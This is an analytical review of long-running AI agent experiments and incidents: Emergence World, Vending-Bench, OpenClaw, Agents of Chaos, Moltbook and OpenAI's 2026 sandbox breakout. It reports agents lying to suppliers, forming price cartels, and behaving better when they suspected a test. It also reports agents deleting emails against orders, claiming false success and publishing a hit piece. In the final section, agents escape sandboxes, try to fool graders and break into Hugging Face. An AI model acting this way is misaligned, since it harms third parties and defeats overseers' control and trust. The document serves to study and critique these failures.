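| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 237 | 59 proposals, 37% rejected |

The crime figures are approximate. The company gave a total of 352 for the mixed world, which differs from the paper's total, and the paper does not explain why. One part of the paper attributes 28 arson attacks to an agent called Flora, and another part attributes 56. But the differences between the worlds are much larger than these inconsistencies.

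Violence may not have caused the Grok world's collapse. Agents can die only by running out of energy or being voted out, so a punch can't kill them directly, though theft can if the victim then can't afford to recharge. The GPT-5-mini agents died because they neglected their own survival, after only two crimes, while the Gemini agents all survived despite hundreds of crimes, so crime was neither necessary nor sufficient for collapse.

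Akkil and colleagues ran each world several times and say the broad outcome was the same each time, but they report only one run per world in detail. The ten agents in a town constantly react to each other, so a run is closer to one observation than to ten. The models were also small and cheap, and the one used in the Grok world does not reason before it acts. The results are therefore poor evidence of how each company's best model would behave.

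The agents rarely used their ability to extend the system. The Claude agents added 32 articles to their constitution, but agents across all five worlds created only two new tools in total and used them nine times.

### What zero crimes and 98% approval mean

The absence of crime in the Claude world is meaningful because those agents had the same opportunities to commit crimes as the others for two weeks. But the crime measure covers only three kinds of act, none of which involves lying.

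To look for lies, Akkil and colleagues had another model classify all 70,489 actions in the five worlds, then checked the suspicious ones against the records of credits and votes. They confirmed 18 lies in the Claude world, more than in any other. Typically, an agent that still had credits told others that it had none and would soon shut down. A false claim sent to five agents counted as five lies, so there were fewer than 18 separate incidents. The count excludes 11 messages that the classifier also flagged, which came from experiments in which Claude agents deliberately spread false claims to see how the others would react.

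The 98% approval rate partly reflects the voting rules. A proposal passed automatically once six agents besides the proposer had voted for it, and the average proposal received 5.7 votes. This suggests that voting usually stopped there and that up to three agents did not need to vote. Opponents could still have voted against a proposal before it passed, but very few did, even though the agents had been instructed not to support everything.

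Akkil and colleagues consider approval above 85% a sign of rubber-stamping, yet they describe the Claude world as "stable deliberative governance". Ten copies of one model are also likely to share blind spots, so their unanimous approval is much weaker evidence that a proposal is good than agreement among ten people who think differently. Developers who hope agents can supervise each other during a long run should not treat such votes as independent checks.

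### Can the first week predict the rest?

Akkil and colleagues argue that predicting long-run outcomes from early data looks feasible, because the worlds had clearly separated within the first week. If they are right, a developer could watch the start of a run closely and stop it if it seemed likely to go badly.

After seven days, the classifier had flagged 249 possible violations in the Gemini world, 127 in the mixed world and none in the Claude world. These counts include failed attempts and some false alarms. But the researchers noticed these differences after they knew the results, and did not use them to predict a new run. Two of the five worlds also had no later behavior to predict, because the Grok agents had all died and the GPT-5-mini agents did nothing after the seventh day.

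Some later events came without any such warning. In the Claude world, the classifier flagged nothing until the tenth day, and all 18 confirmed lies came after the first week. The refund-granting agent in Shao and colleagues' simulation had also behaved well at first. After a week, the Gemini world had about twice as many flagged actions as the mixed world, but all the Gemini agents survived, while seven agents in the mixed world died. Early data may still help predict some outcomes. To find out, researchers would have to choose a prediction rule in advance and test it on many new runs.

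### Does a model behave differently among other models?

The other main claim in the paper is that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the agents around it. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift" and support it by comparing how often each model broke the rules in the two settings:

| Model | Violations per 100 actions, among copies of itself | In the mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3 | 4.2 |
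| Grok | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude | 0 | 0.04 |

The change for Grok is large, and Akkil and colleagues attribute it to the influence of a "low-violation majority". But when they praise the two Claude agents for continuing their research in the same town, they say these agents were exposed to a "high-violation majority". If the same neighbours can count as either a good or a bad influence, their explanation can fit any result.

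The agents' jobs are another possible explanation. On the first day in the Grok world, the intelligence specialist and the conflict mediator got into a fight, and the resource strategist soon joined in. In the mixed world, Gemini controlled the mediator and the strategist, so the three Grok agents had less provocative jobs on average. A fairer test would compare the same characters, controlled by the same model, in both worlds.

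Violation rates also varied between agents running the same model. Of the three Gemini agents in the mixed world, Flora broke the rules in 7.8% of its actions, Mira in 3.1% and Anchor in 0.6%. Flora and Mira committed 216 of the town's 237 recorded violations.

The paper does trace one change in detail. Kade, a Claude agent, committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude world. In the mixed world, Flora repeatedly set fire to buildings, including Kade's home and the library. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora, citing these attacks, and stole credits from it twice. These three violations were Kade's only ones in 4,122 actions in that world. The counts alone are weak evidence that the mixed world changed Kade's behavior, because if Kade had been equally likely to break a rule at any step in either world, all three violations would have fallen in the mixed world about a third of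 the time.

Kade's message is better evidence, because it gives a reason for the change. In the Claude world, nobody burned down Kade's home, so Kade had nothing to avenge. Other agents can create situations that would never arise when a developer tests a model alone. But the message does not show that Kade had adopted Flora's standards, since nearly all of Kade's actions still followed the rules. If bad behaviour spreads from agent to agent, a developer has to watch all of them, but if most of the trouble comes from provocation, restraining two agents might be enough.

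Akkil and colleagues also suggest that crime in the mixed world may have levelled off because the population developed some restraint. According to the company's statement quoted by IFLScience, crime levelled off when seven of the agents died.

### Invented incentives

The agents in the town had unusual reasons to misbehave. Each agent needed "influence", which it could gain by writing good blog posts or by punching and intimidating others, although its instructions also described violence as criminal. The conflict mediator's job was to "manufacture productive conflict", through physical confrontation if necessary. The intelligence specialist had instructions to take what it could, and the arson tool was for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". An agent that sets fire to a library under these conditions may just be playing its assigned role.

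The crime rates are therefore weak evidence of how often the same models would steal or destroy things at work. Comparing the models is more informative because all of them received the same invitations to misbehave and the Claude agents declined.

Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the findings. It sells AI to businesses, and its researchers conclude that companies should test whole systems of agents and install software that blocks forbidden actions, whatever an agent decides. The advice is sensible, and such software would have stopped the arson attacks, but the experiment did not compare towns with and without it. The team has released its prompts and logs, so other researchers can check its analysis.

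In one episode in the mixed world that did not depend on any of these incentives, the agents proposed creating a new resident called Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing for Lux's arrival and wrote a welcome letter. Agents in Vending-Bench have also gone badly wrong by assuming that something had already happened.

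### One agent and a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025), the founders of the agent-testing company Andon Labs, gave an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent had to find suppliers, order goods by email, set prices and collect the earnings, while a second agent did the physical work, such as filling the machine. A language model wrote suppliers' replies, and a formula calculated sales from prices, weather and the day of the week.

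The agent could see the last 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of its history and could save unlimited notes. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, or 5 to 10 hours of real time, but ended early if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Nobody helped during the run. If the agent stopped using its tools, it received an automatic message to continue.

The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, finished with $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476 and no sales, and every model had at least one run that went badly wrong.

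The failures usually began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived on the morning of the expected delivery date in the supplier's email. The goods often came later that day, so the agent's attempt to fill the machine failed. It then began investigating an imaginary problem, when it could have just checked again later.

In its shortest run, Sonnet declared that the business had failed and was closed. When the $2 daily fee continued, it reported a financial crime to the FBI and then refused to do any more work. Another model, o3-mini, spent about 1,300 messages describing its actions instead of using its tools. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action over goods that the supplier had in fact delivered. Models rarely recovered, but after hundreds of useless messages, Gemini 2.0 Flash worked out from the date on a delivery email that its goods had arrived, and started selling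 again.

### Did the agents run out of memory?

Backlund and Petersson concluded that memory limits did not cause the breakdowns. They tested this because an agent whose context is full can no longer see its earliest messages, which might confuse it. They compared the average day on which each of nine models stopped selling with the average day on which its context filled up, and found a correlation of only 0.17, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

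However, the correlation is low because of a single model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, and is 0.81 without it. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling after 25 days, but its context did not fill up until day 111. Its average and minimum scores are identical, which suggests its figures come from only one run.

Even that higher figure would not show that full contexts cause failures. Every run had the same message limit, so a model that used fewer messages per day would fill its context later and have more days to sell. This alone could produce a correlation.

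Haiku stopped selling after 8 days on average, well before its context filled on day 32, while Sonnet continued for 51 days after its context was full. An agent can therefore break down before its context is full, and a full context does not cause a breakdown immediately, though it could still make one more likely. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents that could see more of their history did worse, so enlarging the context may not help.

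### A simulated year, with more profit and more lies

The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year, or 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may go out of business or try to cheat the agent, deliveries can be late, and customers may demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders. It is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year will count.

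The best models now work at a steady rate throughout the year, with no sign of the deterioration seen in 2025. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the following average balances from September and examples of the models' conduct. Some of the examples come from the Arena, a version of Vending-Bench in which several agents run competing machines at the same location.

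| Model | Final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; rejected collusion |

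Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in its context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Opus 5.5, for example, lowered the prices it had paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its old supplier had charged these lower prices. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments from suppliers. Such a note can lead the agent to repeat a bad decision, as an unsafe saved skill can.

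More capable models have not become steadily more dishonest. In February 2026, Futurism reported that a Claude model had formed a price cartel in the Arena and sent competitors to expensive suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) then described a model that formed fewer cartels and earned less money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that deception returned with the next model. But GPT-6 Astra later got the highest score without lying, so success in this simulation does not require dishonesty.

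The models of early 2025 may have seemed more honest partly because they had less opportunity to cheat. The first version of Vending-Bench had no competitors to collude with, and many agents broke down before they had run a business for long. An agent has to stay organised long enough to invent a price history and use it in a negotiation. Agents that perform better over long runs can therefore commit some kinds of misconduct that earlier agents could not, even if they are no more willing to cheat.

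The simulation also does little to discourage misconduct. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes an Arena game in which the agents could write to their "management". Management always replied that it might or might not act on their report, and it never intervened. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to sell drinks for at least $2.15, then charged $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the price, Sol demanded that management punish Opus 5.

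Opus 5 broke 11 such agreements over six games, compared with two for GPT and one for another competitor, Kimi. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 also recognised that price-fixing could break US competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements. Knowing the rule was not enough to make it comply when profit was the only goal and nobody enforced the rule.

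### One agent or many

Kade alone took 4,122 actions during two weeks in Emergence World, which is similar to the number of messages in a simulated year of Vending-Bench. The two simulations are therefore closer in length than their durations suggest. Neither shows what happens after months of real operation.

A simulation with one agent is easier to repeat and understand. Andon Labs can run each model six times, at $104 per run for GPT-6 Sol and $810 for GPT-6 Astra, and see how much the results vary. It can also trace a failure to a particular mistake, such as a misread delivery date, but it needs the logs to do so. *AutoVend* (2026), a related benchmark, points out that final scores alone reveal little about why an agent failed. In a town of ten agents, each event has many possible causes, and only repeated runs could separate them.

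On the other hand, an agent alone has nobody to take revenge on or form a cartel with. The Arena is a useful compromise because the same model can do the same job with and without competitors. Opus 5.5 invented price quotes when it was the only agent in the simulation, so it did not learn this from other agents. Agents that will meet other agents during a long run therefore need to be tested both alone and with others.

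Both methods work less well if the agent realises that it is in a simulation. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th on Vending-Bench 2. According to 新智元's Chinese report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), the model remembered the paper about the benchmark and suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test. It placed small orders and negotiated weakly, so its suspicions may partly explain its low score.

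Such suspicions can also make a model look safer than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the same model a task with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying the task was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference (57% against 53%). These were quick tests of a single task, but they suggest that good behaviour in a simulation is weaker evidence of safety when a model can recognise simulations. This problem is smaller when agents run actual businesses, as in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, but their mistakes then have real consequences.

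## OpenClaw: personal agents that stay switched on

OpenClaw is an open-source program that runs a personal AI agent on the user's own computer or a rented server. Unlike the agents in Vending-Bench, an OpenClaw agent works with its owner's real email, files and accounts, and it keeps running in the background until someone turns it off. In February 2026, one of these agents published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, and another deleted more than 200 of its owner's emails after the owner told it to wait.

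### What keeps the agent running, and what changes

OpenClaw's central component is the *gateway*, a program on the owner's machine that connects to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram (*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, 2026). When a message arrives, the gateway collects the chat history, the agent's skills and a list of permitted tools, and passes them to a language model, which can then run commands on the machine. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) note in *Agents of Chaos* that an agent on a personal computer can by default reach all the computer's files, stored passwords and services.

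Two features let the agent act when nobody has written to it. The first is the *heartbeat*. Every 30 minutes by default, the gateway prompts the model to go through a checklist in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a fixed acknowledgement, which the gateway discards. Otherwise, the agent might answer an email or run a program. The second is the *cron job*, a task that runs at a set time, such as a briefing at seven every morning.

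At the default interval, the agent wakes 48 times a day, or about 17,500 times a year. According to OpenClaw's documentation, messages from these checks are not delivered unless the owner chooses a destination. An owner who keeps the default settings may therefore hear nothing about them.

The model's weights stay fixed, but the agent can edit the text files that hold its personality, its operating instructions and its notes about the user. OpenClaw adds these files to the context on every turn. The agent can also edit a long-term memory file and a log for each day. The default version of SOUL.md, the personality file, includes the line "This file is yours to evolve." The agent can also write programs, schedule new jobs and install skills that other people have written.

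The gateway and its timers keep an OpenClaw agent running, and the editable files let it change over time, but neither makes it open-ended. The user's agent in Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* sends a briefing every morning and reminders about work twice a week. It could do this for years without producing anything its owner would find hard to predict, apart from new calendar entries. An agent with a broad assignment, such as finding and fixing bugs in scientific software, is a better candidate for open-endedness, but nobody seems to have tested whether its work stays novel and learnable.

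Shapira and colleagues' experience suggests that early OpenClaw agents took little initiative. The agents could write their own to-do lists in HEARTBEAT.md and work through them, but very rarely did. They usually asked for detailed instructions, even when their owners had told them to act autonomously. This was partly because software faults often stopped scheduled tasks from starting, but the agents behaved the same way after an update fixed some of these faults. Newer models may well take more initiative.

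### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

The agent in the first incident, which went by MJ Rathbun, offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The library's volunteers had labelled the task "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, rejected the code. Shambaugh gives two reasons in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*: matplotlib requires a human to take part in any new contribution, and the volunteers had set this task aside for beginners to learn from. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a post of about 1,100 words, which contained invented facts and accused Shambaugh of prejudice and gatekeeping.

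The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and said they had told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them, submit the changes and blog about the work, scheduling nearly everything itself. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but not Shambaugh. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

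The operator supervised the agent very little. The operator's messages were typically five to ten words long, and when the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator says nobody ordered the attack or read it before publication. Public records show that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack 8 hours in. When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator told it to act more professionally. The agent posted an apology but left the attack online. The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack.

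It is less clear how the agent's files had changed. Its SOUL.md included the description "scientific programming God" and the instruction "Don't stand down" when it was right. The operator did not know when that instruction, or another line about championing free speech, was added or changed. Some lines contain spelling mistakes that suggest a human author, while others read like a model's writing. The agent had also read Moltbook, the social network for agents, early on, which may have influenced its edits.

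Shambaugh's personal estimate is a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent. The regular activity is good evidence that software did the work, but it doesn't rule out an order from the operator, since a single message would be enough and would barely affect the pattern. The operator also had an obvious reason to play down any involvement.

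The best evidence of how the agent had changed would be a dated history of SOUL.md, which Shambaugh had publicly asked for. Shambaugh later asked the operator to shut the agent down, and Slashdot reports that the operator deleted its virtual machine and server, which made its internal files unrecoverable. Saving a copy of SOUL.md elsewhere after every edit, like the log of self-modifications that Shao and colleagues recommend, might have settled the question.

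### The inbox that its owner could not save from a phone

Summer Yue, the owner in the second incident, is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to TechBriefly (2026), Yue asked an OpenClaw agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until told to. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but on Yue's main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails.

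Willison describes a screenshot of the agent running a command to delete everything older than 15 February except a list of emails to keep, while Yue asked what it was doing. Yue could not stop it with messages from a phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

According to LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error*, the failure happened during *compaction*, when the software condenses the older parts of an agent's history because it has grown too long for the model's context. An instruction that exists only in the conversation can disappear from the condensed version, even if the agent never edits any of its files. This would explain why the failure didn't appear in weeks of testing, since a small inbox may never fill the context. A rule in the agent's instruction file would have been safer than one in the chat because OpenClaw adds that file to the context on every turn, although the model could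 still have disobeyed the rule.

Limiting the agent's access would have been a better safeguard than more supervision. Yue was already watching, but could control the agent remotely only through the chat, where it had already disregarded one instruction. Yue had asked only for suggestions, which the agent could have made with permission to read email but not delete it.

### Agents of Chaos: two weeks with twenty researchers

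Both incidents became known because something had gone visibly wrong, and outsiders had to piece together what happened. Shapira and colleagues instead set up OpenClaw agents themselves and recorded what they did. Six of these agents appear in the experiments. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used the model Kimi K2.5, and Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, which ran around the clock, and a memory that persisted between conversations. The agents could use email and the chat service Discord, run any command on their machines, and edit their own instructions.

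For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave. They found at least ten significant security breaches. The trial shows what can go wrong when people try to cause trouble, but it is much weaker evidence about ordinary use. It was not designed to measure how often failures occur, since the researchers were looking for them and reported the most instructive ones.

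Many failures involved requests from people other than the agent's owner. Agents carried out most such requests that didn't look harmful, even when the requests did nothing for the owner. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. Another refused to reveal a social security number when a researcher asked for it directly, but disclosed it when the researcher asked for the whole email that contained it.

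Agents also reported success when they had failed. A researcher asked Ash to keep a secret and later to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting an email, so it eventually offered to reset its whole email setup, and did so once the researcher agreed. It then announced that the secret was gone, but the owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Ash had deleted only its own access to email, which the owner had to restore by hand. Anyone supervising the agent only by reading its reports would have missed the failure.

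In another set of tests, a researcher asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, and it stopped sensibly after about three minutes. But when asked to watch a file that its own checks would modify, Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. Turning off the heartbeat would not stop these programs, because they run separately from the model.

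In the longest test, a researcher told Ash and Flux to reply to each other's messages with comments and further questions. The agents continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, at little cost. They designed a new protocol for coordinating agents, which nobody had asked for, and saved it as a skill. Neither agent had a reason to stop, and Flux scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely.

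The agents did refuse to help forge emails, and they rejected some attempts to manipulate them. A researcher pressured Ash for over an hour until it agreed to leave a chat server, but a single message from its owner made it stay. It is reassuring that the owner could overrule the researcher, but this required the owner to be present.

The researchers once misjudged whether their agents were acting on their own. An owner saw two agents replying to each other, panicked at what looked like an endless loop, and took Flux down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages.

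### Moltbook and the people behind its agents

The same uncertainty affects most claims about Moltbook, a site that resembles the discussion forum Reddit. Shapira and colleagues report that 2.6 million agents registered in its first weeks, but registrations are a poor measure of activity because an owner can register an agent and never use it.

An agent joins Moltbook by installing a skill. As *Form Without Function* (2026) explains, the skill tells the agent to add a line to its heartbeat file. Every 30 minutes, the agent then downloads a list of instructions from Moltbook and follows them, for example by reading recent posts and perhaps writing one. A person only has to confirm the account by email and with a post on the social network X. Whoever controls Moltbook's server can therefore change what a very large number of agents do without their owners approving or necessarily noticing the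 change.

An early study from Tsinghua University, which Shambaugh cites, estimated that humans posing as agents produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. It is unclear whether these people wrote the posts themselves or prompted an agent to write them.

One way to look for human influence is to examine timing. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reasons that an agent on a heartbeat posts at regular intervals, while people prompt their agents at odd times. It uses the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean:

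$$\mathrm{CoV} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{gap}}}{\mu_{\text{gap}}}.$$

The study treats a value below 0.5 as autonomous and one above 1 as human-prompted. For example, gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.3, although both sets average 4 hours. The study mainly uses a 44-hour shutdown of the site to check this method.

The method can be wrong in both directions. An owner can tell an agent to advertise a product at every heartbeat, and the timing will make the posts look autonomous, as *The Moltbook Illusion* acknowledges. An autonomous agent can also post irregularly, and so look human-directed, if its scheduler is faulty, as Shapira and colleagues' schedulers were that month. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) puts the interval between visits at about four hours but cites a finding that the posts did not reliably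 follow this rhythm. It is safe to say that people directed a large share of what happened on Moltbook, but not that the share was 54%.

*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that posts with risky instructions were more likely than others to attract replies that enforced norms, and suggests that agents may regulate each other without humans. But people may have prompted some of those replies, and the study looked at what agents wrote, not at whether any of them carried out the instructions. Moltbook's voting system, by contrast, gave prominence to cryptocurrency promotions and anti-human manifestos, according to research reviewed in *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*.

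### How long agents work before a person steps in

Most agents in early 2026 worked under much closer supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how long Claude Code, the company's programming agent, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median stretch was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell slightly, perhaps because many new users had joined.

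People also supervised differently as they gained experience. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users who had run 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of stretches compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary, which is plausible but depends on someone watching.

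Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. These judgements are rough because a Claude model made them from limited information. It rated system checks during heartbeats among the most autonomous uses, at 8 out of 10, but gave them only 1.1 for risk.

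These figures understate how long an always-on agent can go without review. An agent that wakes 48 times a day and works for one minute each time has a median stretch of one minute, even if its owner hasn't looked at it for a month. MJ Rathbun's 59 hours of activity also consisted of many short stretches. For such agents, the useful measurement would be the time between human reviews, but Anthropic could not calculate this for outside agents because it had no reliable way to link their separate requests.

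The data are also old for this field. Anthropic has since reported that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, but that figure is total use and doesn't show how long the agent runs without review. By August 2026, some agents had worked with little human guidance for far longer than 45 minutes, as in the eleven-day proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

### What has changed, and the case for these agents

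Since at least December 2025, owners have been able to switch off OpenClaw's heartbeat by setting its interval to zero (*Heartbeat (Gateway)*, 2025). The February 2026 update that Shapira and colleagues installed made scheduled tasks more reliable, which is useful to owners but also means that agents act unprompted more often. Moltbook added a file of rules that limits how often agents may post and restricts new agents. None of these changes would have prevented the attack on Shambaugh or the loss of Yue's emails.

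Other developers have adopted the basic design. Nous Research's agent, Hermes, has a heartbeat that repeats one instruction chosen by the user, such as checking whether a website is still working. According to *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, the instruction runs only when the conversation is idle, so it never interrupts other work. This heartbeat is narrower than a checklist the agent can rewrite, and the user can more easily predict what it will do.

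The main argument for such agents is that they are useful to people who could not have built one. United Nations University points out that earlier tools required users to write code, whereas OpenClaw works for anyone who can send a WhatsApp message. An assistant that has to wait for a prompt also can't alert its owner to an urgent email or remind them of a deadline. Many of these jobs are harmless, and an owner would gain little by approving each one.

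Critics reply that these agents are useful for the same reason they are dangerous. Shambaugh quotes Dania Durnas, a writer at Aikido Security, who argues that an OpenClaw agent without its dangerous powers is just ChatGPT with extra steps. This is too strong, because a morning briefing needs permission to read a calendar but not to change it, and Shapira and colleagues' setup allowed owners to grant exactly that. Béchard (2026), in *OpenClaw*, recommends treating the agent like a new employee, with few permissions and close supervision until it has earned trust. Yue had in effect done this with the test inbox, so a period of good behaviour is a reason to extend an agent's permissions gradually, not to immediately give it the power to delete everything.

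## OpenAI's agents in 2026: unsanctioned contact and a break-in during testing

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without authorisation, and about 700 of them joined the attack. No person was reviewing the agents' actions, although several people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble in the previous two months.

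Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26, a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the METR report, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. Their inquiry was narrower than OpenAI's because OpenAI limited it to seven questions about a period ending on July 13. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's text.

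### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. The instructions allowed only the named flaw and warned that any other method would fail. But the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the named flaw, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

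From July 7, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, and many had a budget large enough to run for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it applies for customers because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

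The agents had no direct internet access and were not supposed to contact each other. But they all installed software from the same internal service, Artifactory, and could leave text there. The models' weights did not change during the test, but anything an agent left in Artifactory remained after that agent's run ended.

### From a missing file to an attack

The first message dates from May 12, when an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach. It left a note in Artifactory that began "Agent seeks" and named the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by May 26 some had used Artifactory to reach the internet. OpenAI thinks the behavior began in exercises that give models an official tool for working together, and that later training reinforced it.

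In early July the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests on July 7. By the next day the agents had a new message board. OpenAI had trained the main research model while the old board existed, so erasing the messages could not remove whatever the model had learned from using the board.

The board at the centre of the attack began late on July 8, when an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted on it, and by July 13 it had more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR. The agents soon discovered how to produce the correct flag for any task, and could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, so they expected a second check on how they had obtained the flag. They spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version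 of the test did not include.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials on the public internet and shared them. The next day agents got into the company's servers, and hundreds dropped other projects to join in. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours took part. According to OpenAI, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes and downloaded four private code repositories.

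At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs but does not know which. The other agents continued until Hugging Face locked them out on July 13.

### Who noticed, and when

The break-in began on July 11, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20. The message boards had by then existed for almost ten weeks, and people had noticed them more than once:

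| Date | Who noticed | What they found | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | Use of a message board and forbidden internet access | Leaders handling the July outage were unaware of the board |
| June 27 | OpenAI's on-call staff, after an automatic alert | An ExploitGym run using an improvised message board | Staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | OpenAI's incident responders, after the crash | Signs that someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing two days later |
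| By July 13 | Hugging Face | The break-in | It cut off access, then disclosed the attack on July 16 |
| July 19 | OpenAI's security monitoring | Unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests |

The entry for June 27 records the failure that is hardest to excuse. The staff on call had correctly identified both the message board and the test that produced it, yet OpenAI says that eight days later the leaders in charge of incident response still did not see the board's significance. The technical report does not explain how the information got lost.

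### July 19: OpenAI's own computers

OpenAI's tests continued after Hugging Face locked the agents out. On July 19, agents gained administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers and read 956 stored secrets, a category that includes passwords and access keys. Some of these agents, which ran on a different unreleased model, used material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage to regain administrator access to it. A later OpenAI account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), describes five agents that built on other agents' work that day, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI says the events did not affect customer data.

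The security alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read the secrets and took over the cluster. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI disclosed its involvement the next day. It thought it had stopped every version of the research model by July 23, but found another still running on July 29.

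### The German wiki

In September, Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters that agents had also used a public website, DseWiki, as a message board (*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*). DseWiki is a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. Other coverage often describes the wiki as abandoned and says the agents used it for two months.

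The public wiki where OpenAI's agents posted was nearly dormant, but it still had a moderator, who deleted much of what they wrote. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-chosen names over six weeks, while Fortune (2026) reports more than 15,000 edits over roughly two months. The difference in duration may depend on whether the last few edits are counted. According to the technology site tbreak, activity dropped after visits from OpenAI's internet addresses on June 21, but a few edits followed into early July.

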